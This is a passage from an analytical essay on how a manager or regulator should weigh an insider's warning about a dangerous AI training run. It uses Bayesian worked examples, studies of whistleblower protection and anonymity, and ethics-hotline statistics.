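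A penalty for lying does not deter honest mistakes, so it cannot raise the manager's estimate above 50 per cent either. A deposit that the insider gets back only if an inspection finds a danger could do so, because it gives honest people with weak grounds a reason not to come forward. Suppose no motivated insider accepted these terms, while 70 per cent of the honest people who were right did, and 30 per cent of those who were wrong. Then 70 per cent of the warnings that came with a deposit would be true. But sincere people who were unsure or short of money would stay silent, and some of them would have been right.

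### Examining the run

The manager can also stop trying to work out what kind of person the engineer is and have someone examine the run. Suppose he can order an inspection that detects 90 per cent of real dangers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe runs, which is probably generous by the standards of real inspections of AI systems. If he inspects every run that draws a warning, the inspectors flag 85.5 of the 95 dangerous runs and about 24.8 of the 495 safe ones. The chance that a flagged run is dangerous is

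85.5 ÷ (85.5 + 24.8) = 78 per cent

If he ignored the warnings and had all 1,000 runs inspected, the inspectors would flag 90 of the 100 dangerous runs and 45 of the 900 safe ones. A flagged run would then have a 67 per cent chance of being dangerous (90 ÷ 135). A flag raises his estimate of the danger by 62 percentage points if he has already heard a warning, whereas a warning raises it by only 11 if the run has already been flagged. A flag multiplies the odds of danger by 18 (0.90 ÷ 0.05), and a warning multiplies them by 1.7 (0.95 ÷ 0.55).

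Suspicion matters much less once an inspection has found something. After such a finding, a manager who thought nine in ten such speakers were motivated would put the chance of danger at 69 per cent, and one who trusted them all would put it at 95 per cent. Both would probably stop the run. An inspection that finds nothing also helps, because it lowers the estimate after a warning from 16 per cent to 2 per cent.

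The manager mostly distrusts the speakers, but their warnings still modestly improve his choice of which runs to inspect. If he could inspect only 100 runs, he would find on average nine dangerous ones by choosing at random, and between 14 and 15 by choosing among the runs that had drawn a warning.

These figures assume that the inspectors' mistakes are independent of the engineer's. If they only reread the notes that misled her, their agreement adds little. The figures also depend heavily on how common dangerous runs are. If only one run in a thousand were dangerous, a warning from someone the manager trusted completely, followed by a flag from the inspectors, would raise his estimate of the probability of danger to just 14 per cent.

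### Evidence that a speaker can withhold but not forge

Sometimes proof already exists, but the person who has it may not show it. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each studied a seller who knows how good a product is and can prove it to a buyer. The seller can withhold the proof but cannot forge it. Both found that a buyer who thinks carefully about why the seller is silent can learn nearly everything the seller knows about the product's quality.

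Suppose each company has a safety score from 0 to 100, all scores are equally likely, and publishing a score costs nothing. If no company published, outsiders would assume each had the average score, 50. Every company above 50 would then gain by publishing. Outsiders would realise that the companies still silent averaged only 25, so those above 25 would publish too. This would continue until only the companies with the lowest scores had any reason to stay silent, and outsiders would take silence as a sign of a very low score.

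If the engineer claims that monitoring was off for two days, and the company has a log that would show otherwise, the company has a strong reason to produce it, so refusing to do so counts against the company. Likewise, if the engineer could safely copy the log and doesn't, a listener may fairly wonder whether it supports her.

This reasoning fails when the silent party has another reason for silence. Suppose a secrecy law or a contract prevents half of the companies from publishing, whatever their scores. Outsiders can no longer assume the worst about a silent company, since it may have a high score it cannot publish. In equilibrium they assume a score of about 41, and any company that is free to publish but has a lower score stays silent because outsiders will then overestimate its score. The same thing happens if outsiders aren't sure that a company ever measured its score.

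An engineer who has signed a confidentiality agreement cannot share documents, so her failure to produce them is almost no evidence of whether her warning is true. Her company can usually release her from the agreement, and refusing to do so is some evidence against it, though an honest company may also refuse in order to protect trade secrets. That reason is much weaker if an inspector has offered to read the log in confidence, so refusing that offer as well is stronger evidence against the company.

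Hard evidence can also mislead when the speaker chooses which part to show. An engineer with a grudge could produce a genuine log from the one bad day in a year, and a company could produce equally genuine logs from the other 364. A listener who knows that the speaker could have left logs out should ask for the rest.

### A second person who says the same

If a second engineer warns about the same run, and her motives and mistakes are independent of the first engineer's, her warning multiplies the odds of danger by 1.7 again. The manager's estimate rises from 16 per cent to 25. Four such warnings in all would raise it to almost 50 per cent, the same as a single warning from someone he trusted.

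Two warners from one social circle give the manager much less evidence. Suppose the engineers examine the run separately but are close friends who would share any hidden motive, so that either both are honest or both are motivated. The manager's estimate then rises only to 16.6 per cent. If both are motivated, they both warn whatever the facts, so he would have expected to hear from the friend anyway.

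Shared mistakes weaken corroboration in a similar way, even when nobody doubts the speakers' honesty. If two completely trusted engineers examine a run independently and both warn of danger, the chance of danger rises to 90 per cent. If both rely on the same faulty dashboard and so make exactly the same errors, it stays at 50 per cent, as if only one had warned. A manager who receives a letter with twenty signatures therefore needs to ask what each person saw and how they came to sign before giving any weight to the number of signatures.

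Requiring several accusers can also change how wrongdoers and witnesses behave. Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, modelled a person in power who may abuse several people, each of whom decides whether to report it. When the punishment is severe, having abused one person makes him less willing to abuse another, because a second report would increase his risk of conviction. The potential accusers are more willing to report when they expect others to report too.

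Together these incentives can make reports almost uninformative, and abuse becomes common. A person he has abused has reason to think that he spared the others, so she expects less support and is less inclined to speak. A person he has spared has reason to think that he abused someone else, so she may be more confident that others would complain too. Reducing the punishment is one of the remedies that Pei and Strulovici identify. Their *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (2020) reaches a similar result for courts that add up accusations to decide whether a defendant committed at least one unspecified offence.

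The model applies only loosely to an AI company that skipped a safety test, because the company would not be choosing victims in this way. But if managers knew that an outside investigation required two independent reports, they could make sure only one person saw each lapse.

### Holding a report until another one matches

Witnesses who would support each other may all stay silent because nobody wants to go first. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposes a way around this. A witness gives her report to a trusted intermediary, who keeps it secret and passes it to the authorities only when someone else makes an allegation against the same person. She doesn't know whether she is the first to report, but she can be sure that she won't be the only accuser if her report is passed on.

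The secrecy also makes the reports better evidence. After a public accusation, investigators have to ask whether later accusers are copying the first one. With an escrow, a witness who has not colluded with anyone cannot know what earlier reports contain, or even that they exist. If two engineers separately describe the same gap in monitoring, a shared grudge probably doesn't explain it, because people inventing complaints would be unlikely to invent the same gap.

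An escrowed report also preserves details that a witness might later forget, and its date can help an insider suspected of acting on a grudge. But Ayres and Unkovic worry that an accused person who first hears of an allegation years later may struggle to reconstruct what happened, so they suggest letting potential defendants deposit their own accounts at the time.

Ayres and Unkovic tested the escrow idea in a simulation of professors who harass students. In the main version, 10 per cent of victims would complain directly, and 20 per cent of the silent ones would come forward after somebody else had. When an escrow was available, 15 per cent of the silent victims and 5 per cent of those who would have complained directly used it instead. This raised the chance that a harasser faced investigation from 27.3 to 31.2 per cent. The improvement is modest, and the inputs were guesses collected informally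 from professors and students.

In the simulation, about 74 per cent of the deposited reports were never matched, so nobody acted on them. This rose to 97 per cent when the rules required three matching reports instead of two. The escrow also slightly reduced the chance of catching someone who had harassed only one student, because a few victims who would otherwise have complained directly deposited reports that could not be matched. If 70 per cent of victims would have complained directly without an escrow, adding one reduced the total number of investigations. For these reasons, Ayres and Unkovic would let a witness turn her deposit into an ordinary complaint at any time.

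They extend the proposal to whistleblowers in companies and government, and even to sources who want to go to a newspaper only if others do too. In AI companies, it seems best suited to lapses that recur and that several people see, such as repeated pressure to shorten safety tests. It is badly suited to a single dangerous training run that one engineer has noticed, because the run may finish before anyone else reports it. Friends can also agree to deposit matching stories, so investigators would still need to ask whether the two witnesses knew each other.

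### Responding without exposing the source

An authority that acts on every report at once can deter people from reporting, as a model in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2019) shows. In the model, an authority uses a potential whistleblower's unverifiable messages to decide when to intervene against someone who may be misbehaving. That person can credibly threaten to retaliate against the whistleblower if the authority intervenes. If the authority responds too closely to the messages, its interventions reveal what the whistleblower said, and communication stops.

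Suppose a regulator visits an AI company after every report and at no other time. When an inspector arrives, the managers know that somebody has reported them, and if only three people knew about the problem, they have only three suspects. They can tell those three in advance that a visit will end their careers. The threat is easy to maintain, because the company has to carry it out only if someone reports. If the threat works, nobody reports the problem, and the regulator takes the lack of reports as a sign that nothing is wrong.

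The regulator can protect its sources by sometimes visiting without a report and sometimes not visiting after one, so that a visit is weaker evidence that someone reported. Suppose someone reports the company in one month out of ten. If the regulator visits in 80 per cent of the months with a report and 20 per cent of the months without one, only 31 per cent of visits follow a report. If the company punished its staff after every visit, more than two-thirds of the time it would be punishing people who had said nothing. That would hurt the company and give employees less reason to keep quiet. The engineer can no longer be certain that her report will bring an inspector, but she can plausibly deny having made it.

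This requires the regulator to ignore some true reports and make visits that no one has asked for. Those extra visits are still useful if the inspections are good, since in the earlier example an inspection was informative even without a warning. The same caution applies inside a company. A manager who stops a run an hour after the engineer leaves his office has taken her seriously, but he has also let everyone know that she complained.

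### Acting on a warning that is too weak to justify a halt

The manager can decide what to do without settling whether he believes the engineer. How likely the danger must be before he acts depends on what each action costs. Suppose that stopping the run costs $20 million and that letting a dangerous run continue costs $100 million. If these are his only choices, he should stop it when the chance of danger is above 20 per cent. After a warning from the engineer, whom he half suspects, he puts the chance at 16 per cent. Letting the run continue then costs $16 million on average, which is less than the $20 million cost of stopping it, so he ignores her warning.

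Now suppose that he can order the inspection described above for $8 million, including the cost of pausing the run while it takes place. He will stop the run if the inspectors flag it and let it continue if they don't. With p as the chance of danger before the inspection, the average total cost in millions of dollars is

8 + 20 × [0.9p + 0.05(1 − p)] + 100 × 0.1p = 9 + 27p

The second term on the left is the cost of stopping flagged runs, and the third is the cost of the dangers that the inspectors miss. At a 16 per cent chance of danger, the total is $13.3 million, which is less than the cost of either ignoring the warning or stopping at once. Inspection is the best choice whenever the chance of danger is between about 12 and 41 per cent.

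| What the manager has heard | Chance of danger | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|
| No report either way | 10% | Let the run continue |
| One warning from a half-suspected speaker | 16% | Inspect |
| Two warnings from friends who would share a motive | 17% | Inspect |
| Two independent warnings | 25% | Inspect |
| One warning with a sacrifice | 36% | Inspect |
| One warning from a fully trusted speaker | 50% | Stop the run |

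If the manager can choose to inspect, the engineer can persuade him to act as long as he thinks fewer than about 74 per cent of people like her are motivated, compared with 35 per cent without that option. She has given no new proof of her sincerity, but she is asking for something he can grant despite his doubts. An insider who expects suspicion may therefore do better to ask for an inspection than for a halt.

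The argument depends on the costs. An inspection would not help if the run would finish before it did, or if it cost as much as stopping the run. If a dangerous run would cost $10 billion, the manager should stop any run with more than a 0.2 per cent chance of danger. If one run in ten is dangerous, he would then stop this one even without a warning.

If a manager always inspects, someone with a grudge can easily cost the company $8 million by complaining. More people with such motives will then complain, and once the manager thinks they make up more than 74 per cent of potential speakers, he should stop responding. But each inspection produces a result within days or weeks, so an engineer whose warnings lead to inspections can build a record of being right about particular runs. In Morris's model, though, even that record would count slightly against her.

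## Experiments on how listeners judge accusers and advisers

The manager in the earlier examples applies Bayes' rule perfectly, but real listeners may discount a suspected speaker too much or too little. Experimenters can study this by giving different people the same report and changing one detail about the person who makes it. But they can't say that listeners discount too much unless they also know how often the reports are true, and few studies measure that. One study of whistleblower protection laws does, and it comes close to producing wrongful suspicion in a laboratory.

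### Legal protection and the prosecutor's response

Critics of whistleblower protection laws warn that poor performers will invent complaints to keep their jobs, and that authorities will then take every complaint less seriously. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2020) tested both fears with 648 people, nearly all students in Hamburg, who played a game for money in groups of four. In each group, an employer, an employee and a prosecutor made decisions, and a third party suffered if the employer misbehaved. Each round had four steps.

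1. The employer learns whether the employee is highly productive (worth 80 points) or less productive (30 points), then decides whether to misbehave. Misbehaving earns the employer 50 points and costs the third party 70.
2. The employee decides whether to report the employer, and may do so even if the employer has done nothing wrong.
3. The prosecutor sees only whether there is a report, and decides whether to investigate. An investigation always uncovers the truth. If the employer has misbehaved, it leads to a fine of 60 points and reduces the third party's loss to 50.
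4. The employer decides whether to dismiss the employee, who earns 40 points by staying and nothing otherwise. A replacement is worth 70 points, so the employer gains by dismissing a less productive employee and keeping a highly productive one.

The players all knew the payoffs and met new partners in each of 30 rounds. The experimenters paid them for three rounds chosen at random. The instructions avoided loaded words, so employers chose between "circle" and "triangle". A fictitious law prohibited choosing triangle because it harmed the third party.

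In one version of the experiment, the employer could dismiss anybody. In another, an employee who had sent a report, true or false, was safe from dismissal. This protection increased both true and false reports. When employers misbehaved, the share of highly productive employees who reported it rose from 64 to 89 per cent, and the share of less productive ones from 76 to 97 per cent. Less productive employees, who could otherwise expect to lose their jobs, accused innocent employers 23 per cent of the time without protection and 81 per cent with it.

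Prosecutors investigated 93 per cent of reports when employees had no protection and only 65 per cent when they did. Although protected employees reported more misbehaviour, more therefore escaped detection with protection (38 per cent) than without it (29 per cent). Employers did not behave any better when employees were protected.

The payoffs make it possible to work out whether the prosecutors were right to investigate less. An investigation costs the prosecutor 10 points if the employer is guilty and 20 if the employer is innocent. Ignoring a report costs 20 points if the employer is guilty and nothing otherwise. If q is the chance that the employer is guilty, an investigation is the cheaper choice when

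10q + 20(1 − q) < 20q

which means when q is above two-thirds. Without protection, 71 per cent of reports were true, and with it only 58 per cent were. A prosecutor who knew these figures and cared only about points would therefore have investigated every report in the first version and none in the second. On this reckoning, the prosecutors who investigated 65 per cent of protected reports were not suspicious enough. But a prosecutor who gave the third party's losses as much weight as the cost of investigating would have investigated whenever q was above 40 per cent, which covers both versions.

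Mechtenberg and colleagues then tested two stricter kinds of protection. One protected employees only if the prosecutor investigated their report. The other protected them only if the investigation found misbehaviour, so a false report gained them nothing.

| Who is safe from dismissal | Reports that were true | Reports that prosecutors investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 71% | 93% |
| Anyone who reports | 58% | 65% |
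| Anyone whose report leads to an investigation | 54% | 79% |
| Only those whose report proves true | 76% | 79% |

The share of true reports rises from 54 to 76 per cent between the last two rows, but prosecutors' behaviour doesn't change. The reports in the last row are more reliable than when nobody had protection, yet prosecutors ignored 21 per cent of them, compared with 7 per cent when nobody had protection. By either of the calculations above, prosecutors should have investigated all of these reports. Most of the employees they ignored were telling the truth, and prosecutors doubted them because of an incentive to lie that the rules had already removed.

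Mechtenberg and colleagues suggest that prosecutors may underestimate how informative reports are when protection exists. Another possible explanation is that prosecutors found reports more credible when employees took a risk by making them, and less credible when protection reduced that risk. Without protection, employers dismissed 30 per cent of the highly productive employees who reported and only about 1 per cent of those who kept quiet. The comparison with the first row is slightly confounded, because under the two stricter rules the employer learned of a report only if the prosecutor investigated it.

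In *Whistle-Blower Protection*, an earlier version of the same work, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2017) blamed fraudulent claims for weakening prosecutors' incentive to investigate. The final version says such claims cannot fully explain the drop.

The drop appeared again when the researchers ran the game with new participants and made the replacement no better than a less productive employee. Prosecutors investigated 94 per cent of reports without protection and 65 per cent with it. This time protection did deter some misbehaviour. Among employers with less productive employees, the share who misbehaved fell from 50 to 32 per cent. *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection* (Wallmeier, 2023) studied a different game, in which a manager could embezzle money before playing a game of trust with an employee who had seen it. The results suggest that protection could deter wrongdoing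 but might also damage cooperation between manager and employee.

These results suggest that some listeners may think a protected engineer risked little by complaining, and that they may go on thinking so even if the law protects only people whose complaints prove true. The results are not a good argument against protecting AI insiders, who may have true things to report and who have more to lose than the 40 points at stake in the experiment.

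### Anonymous accusers

An engineer who doesn't trust the law to protect her can withhold her name. Her manager then can't examine her motives or easily ask her what she meant.

The study that seemed to best measure how much anonymity weakens an accusation is no longer usable. *Effects of Anonymous Whistle‐Blowing and Perceived Reputation Threats* (Hunton and Rose, 2011) described an experiment in which 83 experienced members of audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee a company's accounts, judged an allegation that senior executives had falsified financial reports. The paper reported that members found the allegation less credible and assigned less money to investigating it when it came through an anonymous channel, and also when it threatened their own reputations.

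The journal retracted the paper in 2015. According to the retraction notice, reproduced in Retraction Watch's *Former accounting prof adds his 32nd retraction* (2015), Hunton's university had found compelling evidence that he fabricated data in two other studies. He had also generated the data for this one and, when asked, supplied nothing to show that they were valid. Rose, his co-author, told Retraction Watch that he had requested the retraction himself after reading the university's report. The paper is therefore not evidence for the effect it described, though the effect may still be real.

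Better evidence comes from chief audit executives, who run companies' internal audit departments and often handle such reports. In *Chief Audit Executives' Evaluations of Whistle-Blowing Allegations*, Guthrie, Norman and Rose (2012) gave 79 of these executives and their deputies a report of false accounting from either a named or an anonymous source. Participants rated the anonymous report significantly less credible. The experiment comes from a dissertation, which Guthrie (2008) summarised in *The Effects of Reputation Threat and Whistle-Blowing Report Source*. The 94 participants in that study assigned about as much money to investigating the anonymous report as the named one. Their comments suggest that they deliberately set aside their doubts and meant to investigate the anonymous report fully.

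Half of the participants read that the wrongdoer had exploited serious weaknesses in controls that their own department was supposed to check. They found the allegation less credible than did participants who read that the wrongdoer had got around the controls. That looks like self-protection, although they did not report feeling a greater threat to their reputations. The dissertation found no significant difference in spending, while the 2012 article reports that the more embarrassing allegation got more resources.

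There is no longer a sound basis for Guthrie's conclusion that audit executives were more diligent than audit committee members. The committee members appeared to give anonymous reports less money, but those figures came from a 2008 version of Hunton and Rose's study.

Listeners may find anonymous reports less credible partly because they cannot ask the sender questions. Young, Courtney and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of anonymous, two-way, computer-mediated communication on perceived whistleblower credibility*, asked investigators to judge simulated exchanges with a whistleblower. When the whistleblower could only send a report, investigators found anonymous reports less credible than named ones. When messages went both ways, the difference was no longer statistically significant, though this does not show that it had disappeared. Investigators assigned similar amounts of money to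 anonymous and named reports.

Young (2015) describes such an experiment in detail in *The design and evaluation of an anonymous, two-way, ethics management reporting system*. Compliance officers and accountants played an outside consultant to a fictitious maker of coated glass, whose chief executive wanted to backdate sales of about $2 million. They read a transcript, rated its credibility from 0 to 100, and decided how much of a $100,000 budget to spend on an investigation. Any money they saved would go to a compliance programme the company badly needed.

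The transcripts varied in the accuser's name and in how the accuser disclosed the facts. Some accusers told everything at once, some gave half the facts and supplied the rest when the investigator asked, and others replied without adding anything or never replied. Young wanted to separate the value of new facts from the effect of receiving another message. He found strong evidence that two-way communication can narrow the gap between anonymous and named accusers. However, his participants only read the conversations, while a real investigator could choose questions that an impostor would find hard to answer.

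In Guthrie's experiment and a later one by Young and colleagues, people doubted anonymous accusers more but did not spend less on checking their accusations. This fits the calculation in which a manager who half suspects the engineer still does best to inspect the run. Professionals with a duty to investigate seem able to act before they have decided whom to believe. Journalists and members of the public have no such duty and usually no budget for investigations.

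### Speaking against one's own interest

A named speaker can sometimes escape suspicion by saying something that a person with the suspected motive would not say. Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966), in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*, had people read a criminal's or a prosecutor's views on how much power courts and prosecutors should have. The criminal persuaded hardly anybody when he argued for less power, but when he argued for more, which would make his own life harder, he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* cites this study to illustrate a general tendency to trust people who have nothing to gain.

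Eagly, Wood and Chaiken (1978), in *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change*, distinguished two reasons for discounting a speaker. Listeners may suspect a "reporting bias", where the speaker is unwilling to say what he thinks, or a "knowledge bias", where his background has distorted his picture of the facts. Participants read a politician's argument for protecting the environment. If he was addressing supporters of business or had a business background, they expected him to take the other side. They thought him less biased, and were more persuaded, when his argument defied their expectations.

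The two biases correspond closely to doubts about sincerity and competence. An engineer who tells a room of investors that the company's product is unsafe gives them good reason to think she means it. If she has spent ten years among people who fear AI, they may still suspect that her view of the facts is skewed. To answer that suspicion, she would need the kind of record that counts in an adviser's favour in Morris's model, such as having called an earlier AI system safe.

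Participants in both experiments knew which claims would serve the speaker's interests. Listeners disagree about this when the speaker is from an AI company. When a chief executive calls his own product dangerous, one listener hears an admission that hurts his interests and another hears a boast. An admission that staff skipped a safety test is less ambiguous because it doesn't make the product look powerful.

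### Declaring an interest

Insiders who can't speak against their interests can at least declare them. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested whether this helps the listener. Students estimated the value of jars of coins with advice from other students, who had looked at the jars more closely. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others earned more if it was high. The experimenters disclosed the second group's conflict of interest to some estimators but not to others.

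| Advisers' incentive | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | about $16.50 | about $14 |
| A high estimate, undisclosed | about $20 | about $17 |
| A high estimate, disclosed | about $24 | about $18 |

Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by about $6 instead of $3. But the advisers had raised their figures by another $4, so the final estimates were higher than when the conflict stayed hidden. Disclosure left the estimators worse off and the advisers better off. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers feel freer to exaggerate once the listener has been warned, and that they also exaggerate to offset the discount they expect. The second reason also applies in the model of a sender with a known bias, where the sender exaggerates more as the listener discounts more, and vice versa.

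When listeners discount a warning because the speaker disclosed a conflict of interest, an honest insider loses credibility and gains nothing. Suppose an engineer discloses that she owns shares in a rival company and then describes the danger exactly as she sees it. Her listener will discount her warning for an exaggeration she never made. He can't tell from her disclosure how much to discount it, and a less scrupulous speaker can make the same disclosure and inflate the danger to compensate.

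This result counts against relying on disclosure alone, but it is a poor reason to keep a conflict of interest secret, because nobody in the experiment later discovered a hidden interest, as a journalist might. The engineer would probably do better to declare her shares and give her listener something he can check, so that he has less need to guess how much to discount her warning.

### Employees who challenge and employees who support

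Managers may react to the change a warning would require as well as to the speaker's motives. *The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) compared employees who challenge current practice with employees who speak up in support of it. In a field study and two experiments, managers judged the challengers to be worse performers and endorsed their ideas less, partly because the challengers seemed less loyal and more threatening.

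Outside a laboratory, listeners might judge challengers harshly because the challengers really are worse at their jobs or have worse ideas. Experiments can make that explanation less likely by comparing reactions to different ways of speaking up under controlled conditions. An engineer who says that a run should stop is challenging her manager's plan, so she may look disloyal before he has considered her evidence. She could try to present the same finding, without toning it down, as help in reaching a goal he already has, such as a launch that won't have to be reversed.

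The speaker's gender may matter too, but researchers disagree about how. *Reject or Protect?*, an article on workplace abuse, describes two lines of research. One suggests that third parties tend to disregard women who report abuse. The other, which is newer and less established, suggests that women's reports lead to more corrective action than men's. Both concern abuse rather than technical danger, so they give little basis for predicting how a manager would treat a female engineer's warning about a training run.

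### How much the listener has at stake

Listeners with a practical interest in a question seem to pay less attention to who is speaking. In an experiment in Chaiken's *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing* (1980), students read a message from a likable or an unlikable person who gave either two or six arguments. Students who expected to discuss the topic later changed their opinions more after reading six arguments than after reading two, and the speaker's likability made no difference. Students who expected to discuss a different topic were persuaded more by the likable speaker.

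A regulator who must defend a decision in court is probably more like the students preparing for a discussion, while someone scrolling past a headline about AI is more like the other students. If so, further arguments would help an insider most with officials and least with the wider public. However, a careful listener who sensibly ignores whether he likes an engineer still has good reason to consider evidence that she is lying.

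The effect of suspicion can also fade. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, found that people at first discounted material from untrustworthy sources, but over time separated the content from its source and came to accept it. Later attempts to reproduce this "sleeper effect" had mixed results. Even where it occurs, it comes too late for an engineer who wants to stop a training run this week, and it helps false warnings as much as true ones.

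### Who delivers a warning about AI

A direct test would be easy to design. Experimenters could give everyone the same warning about AI and attribute it at random to the head of an AI company, an employee who has just left, or an academic. Randomised studies that isolate the messenger's effect in this way seem rare, and there may be none from 2024 to 2026.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes a survey experiment that varies the message rather than its source. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading one of five packets of texts. Four packets covered either language models or recommendation systems, in language that either did or did not make them sound human. The fifth contained articles about severe, large-scale risks to society. Comparing the answers before and after can show whether alarming material changes opinions,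 but not whether readers would have reacted differently if it had come from someone else.

Horne (2024), in *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, varied the source of warnings, though the warnings were about false news. In an online experiment, 2,049 participants saw labels attributed to the social media platform, other users, fact checkers or an AI system. All four reduced trust in false information, and the AI labels were modestly more effective than the others. Labels from other users were the only ones that didn't significantly reduce people's willingness to share it.

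The AI labels were significantly more effective than any of the others among people with little trust in news organisations, but no better among people with high trust. The best messenger for a warning about AI might likewise depend on whom the audience already distrusts, so an average over the whole public could hide large differences. Applying the ranking of the labels to insiders' warnings would be a mistake, because a label on a news story doesn't accuse the employer of the person issuing it.

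A study of AI messengers would also need to measure separately whether people think the speaker believes the warning and whether they think it is true. Several of the experiments above combine the two in a single credibility rating. If a departing engineer scored higher than a chief executive on that rating, researchers could not tell whether people thought her more honest or better informed.

### From the laboratory to an AI company

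A well-run experiment can show that one feature of an accuser, such as anonymity, changed how people responded, because participants are randomly assigned to read different versions of an accusation. This is harder to show with real accusations, because people who report anonymously may have different complaints from those who give their names.

The experiments achieve this clarity by leaving out much of what makes an AI warning difficult. The Hamburg students earned about €21 each, including €12 for turning up, and met new partners every round. Prosecutors therefore couldn't learn that a particular employee was usually right, and employees didn't have to keep working beside the people they had accused. A manager deciding whether to stop a training run may have his career at stake and may have known the engineer who is warning him for ten years. Experiments with strangers can't show whether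 knowing the engineer that long would make him more or less suspicious.

The auditors in these studies judged allegations of false accounting, which they know how to investigate, and the Hamburg prosecutors could give up a few points to learn the truth for certain. But an engineer's claim that a model hides its reasoning may remain in dispute even after an inspection, and a manager who doesn't understand the claim may give more weight to her reputation than these experiments suggest.

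A large AI company could test some of this on real complaints. It might remove the names from a random half of its internal reports before reviewers decide which to investigate. The reviewers would face real stakes and real technical claims. To find out whether they had been too suspicious, the company would also have to investigate a random sample of the reports they dismissed.

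## Records of workplace reports and what became of them

Many companies log each report to their ethics hotline, investigate it, and record whether it was substantiated, so they can learn how investigated complaints turn out without running an experiment. Unlike the students in Hamburg, the people who make these reports have real jobs to lose. But the company that receives a complaint usually also decides whether it is true.

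### How often investigators find a report true

NAVEX sells hotlines and complaint-handling software, and publishes yearly figures from its customers. Its *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. NAVEX calculates the share of allegations that investigators found wholly or partly true at each organisation, then takes the median so that a few huge employers don't dominate the result. The median was 44 per cent overall, 50 per cent for named reports and 34 per cent for anonymous ones.

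Auditors therefore have some reason to find anonymous reports less credible, as they did in Guthrie's experiment. But if a manager threw anonymous reports away, about a third of those discarded would be true. The difference between anonymous and named reports may also have little to do with honesty, because people report some subjects anonymously more often than others, and some subjects are easier to prove.

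| Subject of the report | Anonymous reports | Substantiation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent threat to people, animals or property | 7% | 83% |
| Data privacy | 8% | 74% |
| Theft or misuse of company assets | 21% | 74% |
| Product quality and safety | 18% | 69% |
| Health and safety | 30% | 64% |
| Discrimination | 40% | 32% |
| Retaliation | 31% | 16% |

If a sample contained 100 reports about data privacy and 100 about discrimination, and anonymous reports held up as often as named ones within each subject, then at the rates in the table 57 per cent of the named reports would hold up but only 39 per cent of the anonymous ones. This is because most of the anonymous reports would be about discrimination. These two subjects were chosen to make the effect large, so subject probably explains only part of the real gap. Another part may arise because investigators have nobody to question. In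 the typical organisation, senders returned to the system to follow up only 31 per cent of anonymous reports.

NAVEX's substantiation rate also excludes reports that investigators closed for lack of information. Suppose a company receives 100 anonymous reports, closes 30 for that reason, and finds 24 of the other 70 true. Its substantiation rate is 34 per cent, although it has confirmed only 24 per cent of the reports it received, and nobody knows how many of the 30 closed reports were true.

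Investigators uphold 74 per cent of reports of theft from the company and 16 per cent of reports of retaliation, the two kinds of complaint in which the company's own interests are plainest. The company is the victim of the theft, while the person accused of retaliation is often a manager, and a finding against him could bring a lawsuit. The figures don't show that companies protect themselves, because theft is easier to prove and people may often be mistaken about why their boss treated them badly. But nobody outside the company checked these decisions, and an engineer who says her employer is training a dangerous model is accusing the company, as someone who reports retaliation does.

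NAVEX has an interest in hotlines looking worthwhile, which is a reason for caution about the overall substantiation rate. That interest explains less well why reports of retaliation are substantiated so much less often than reports of theft. None of the figures measures lying, because misunderstandings and fabrications both count as unsubstantiated. Organisations took no action on about 14 per cent of the reports they had found to be true.

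Reports made outside the hotline and web form, mostly in person, had the highest substantiation rate of any channel, at 60 per cent. People may bring their best-supported complaints to someone they know. Alternatively, managers may log a conversation only if they already believe the complaint, in which case the rate would mainly reflect how managers choose what to record.

### More reports and fewer lawsuits

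In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch (2020) tested whether companies whose employees complain more have more wrong with them. They used nearly two million internal reports made to more than 1,000 listed American firms between 2004 and 2017. NAVEX supplied the reports, and a research project at Good Jobs First supplied records of government fines, as Welch explains in NAVEX's *The Value of Whistleblowing and Hotline Reporting*. They compared what later happened to firms whose employees used the reporting system heavily with what happened to firms whose employees used it little.

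An increase of one standard deviation in the use of internal whistleblowing systems, very roughly the difference between an average firm and one in the top sixth, was associated with 3.8 per cent fewer pending lawsuits in the following year and 9.1 per cent less money paid in settlements, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. The difference in lawsuits is small, about 96 pending lawsuits instead of 100. The association was stronger over three years. Firms with healthy systems also received fewer and lower fines, according to Constantine Cannon's *Interview with George Washington University Professor Kyle Welch*.

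Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, compare a firm with many internal reports to a family whose teenager brings problems to the dinner table. They read a high number of reports as a sign that managers are trying to deal with problems before they become lawsuits. The figures can't establish that the reports themselves prevented anything, because well-run firms might both encourage complaints and give people fewer reasons to sue. Either way, it would be a mistake to infer from many internal warnings that a company is unusually dangerous, or from silence that it is safe.

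Welch also says that second-hand reports turned out to be more credible than people had thought. That is some help to an engineer who learned of a skipped safety test from the colleague who skipped it. A listener might dismiss her account as gossip, but he would learn from it whom to ask.

### Who brings fraud to light

Hotline records contain only what people reported inside the company. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) instead examined all the reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 to find out who had detected each one. They concluded that exposing fraud "takes a village". Investors, auditors and the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American investment markets, played a smaller part than one would expect. An earlier draft credited employees with 19 per cent of the cases, industry regulators with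 16 and the media with 14. Before a 2002 American law tightened the rules on corporate accounts, people whose job included looking for fraud had found only 35 per cent of the cases.

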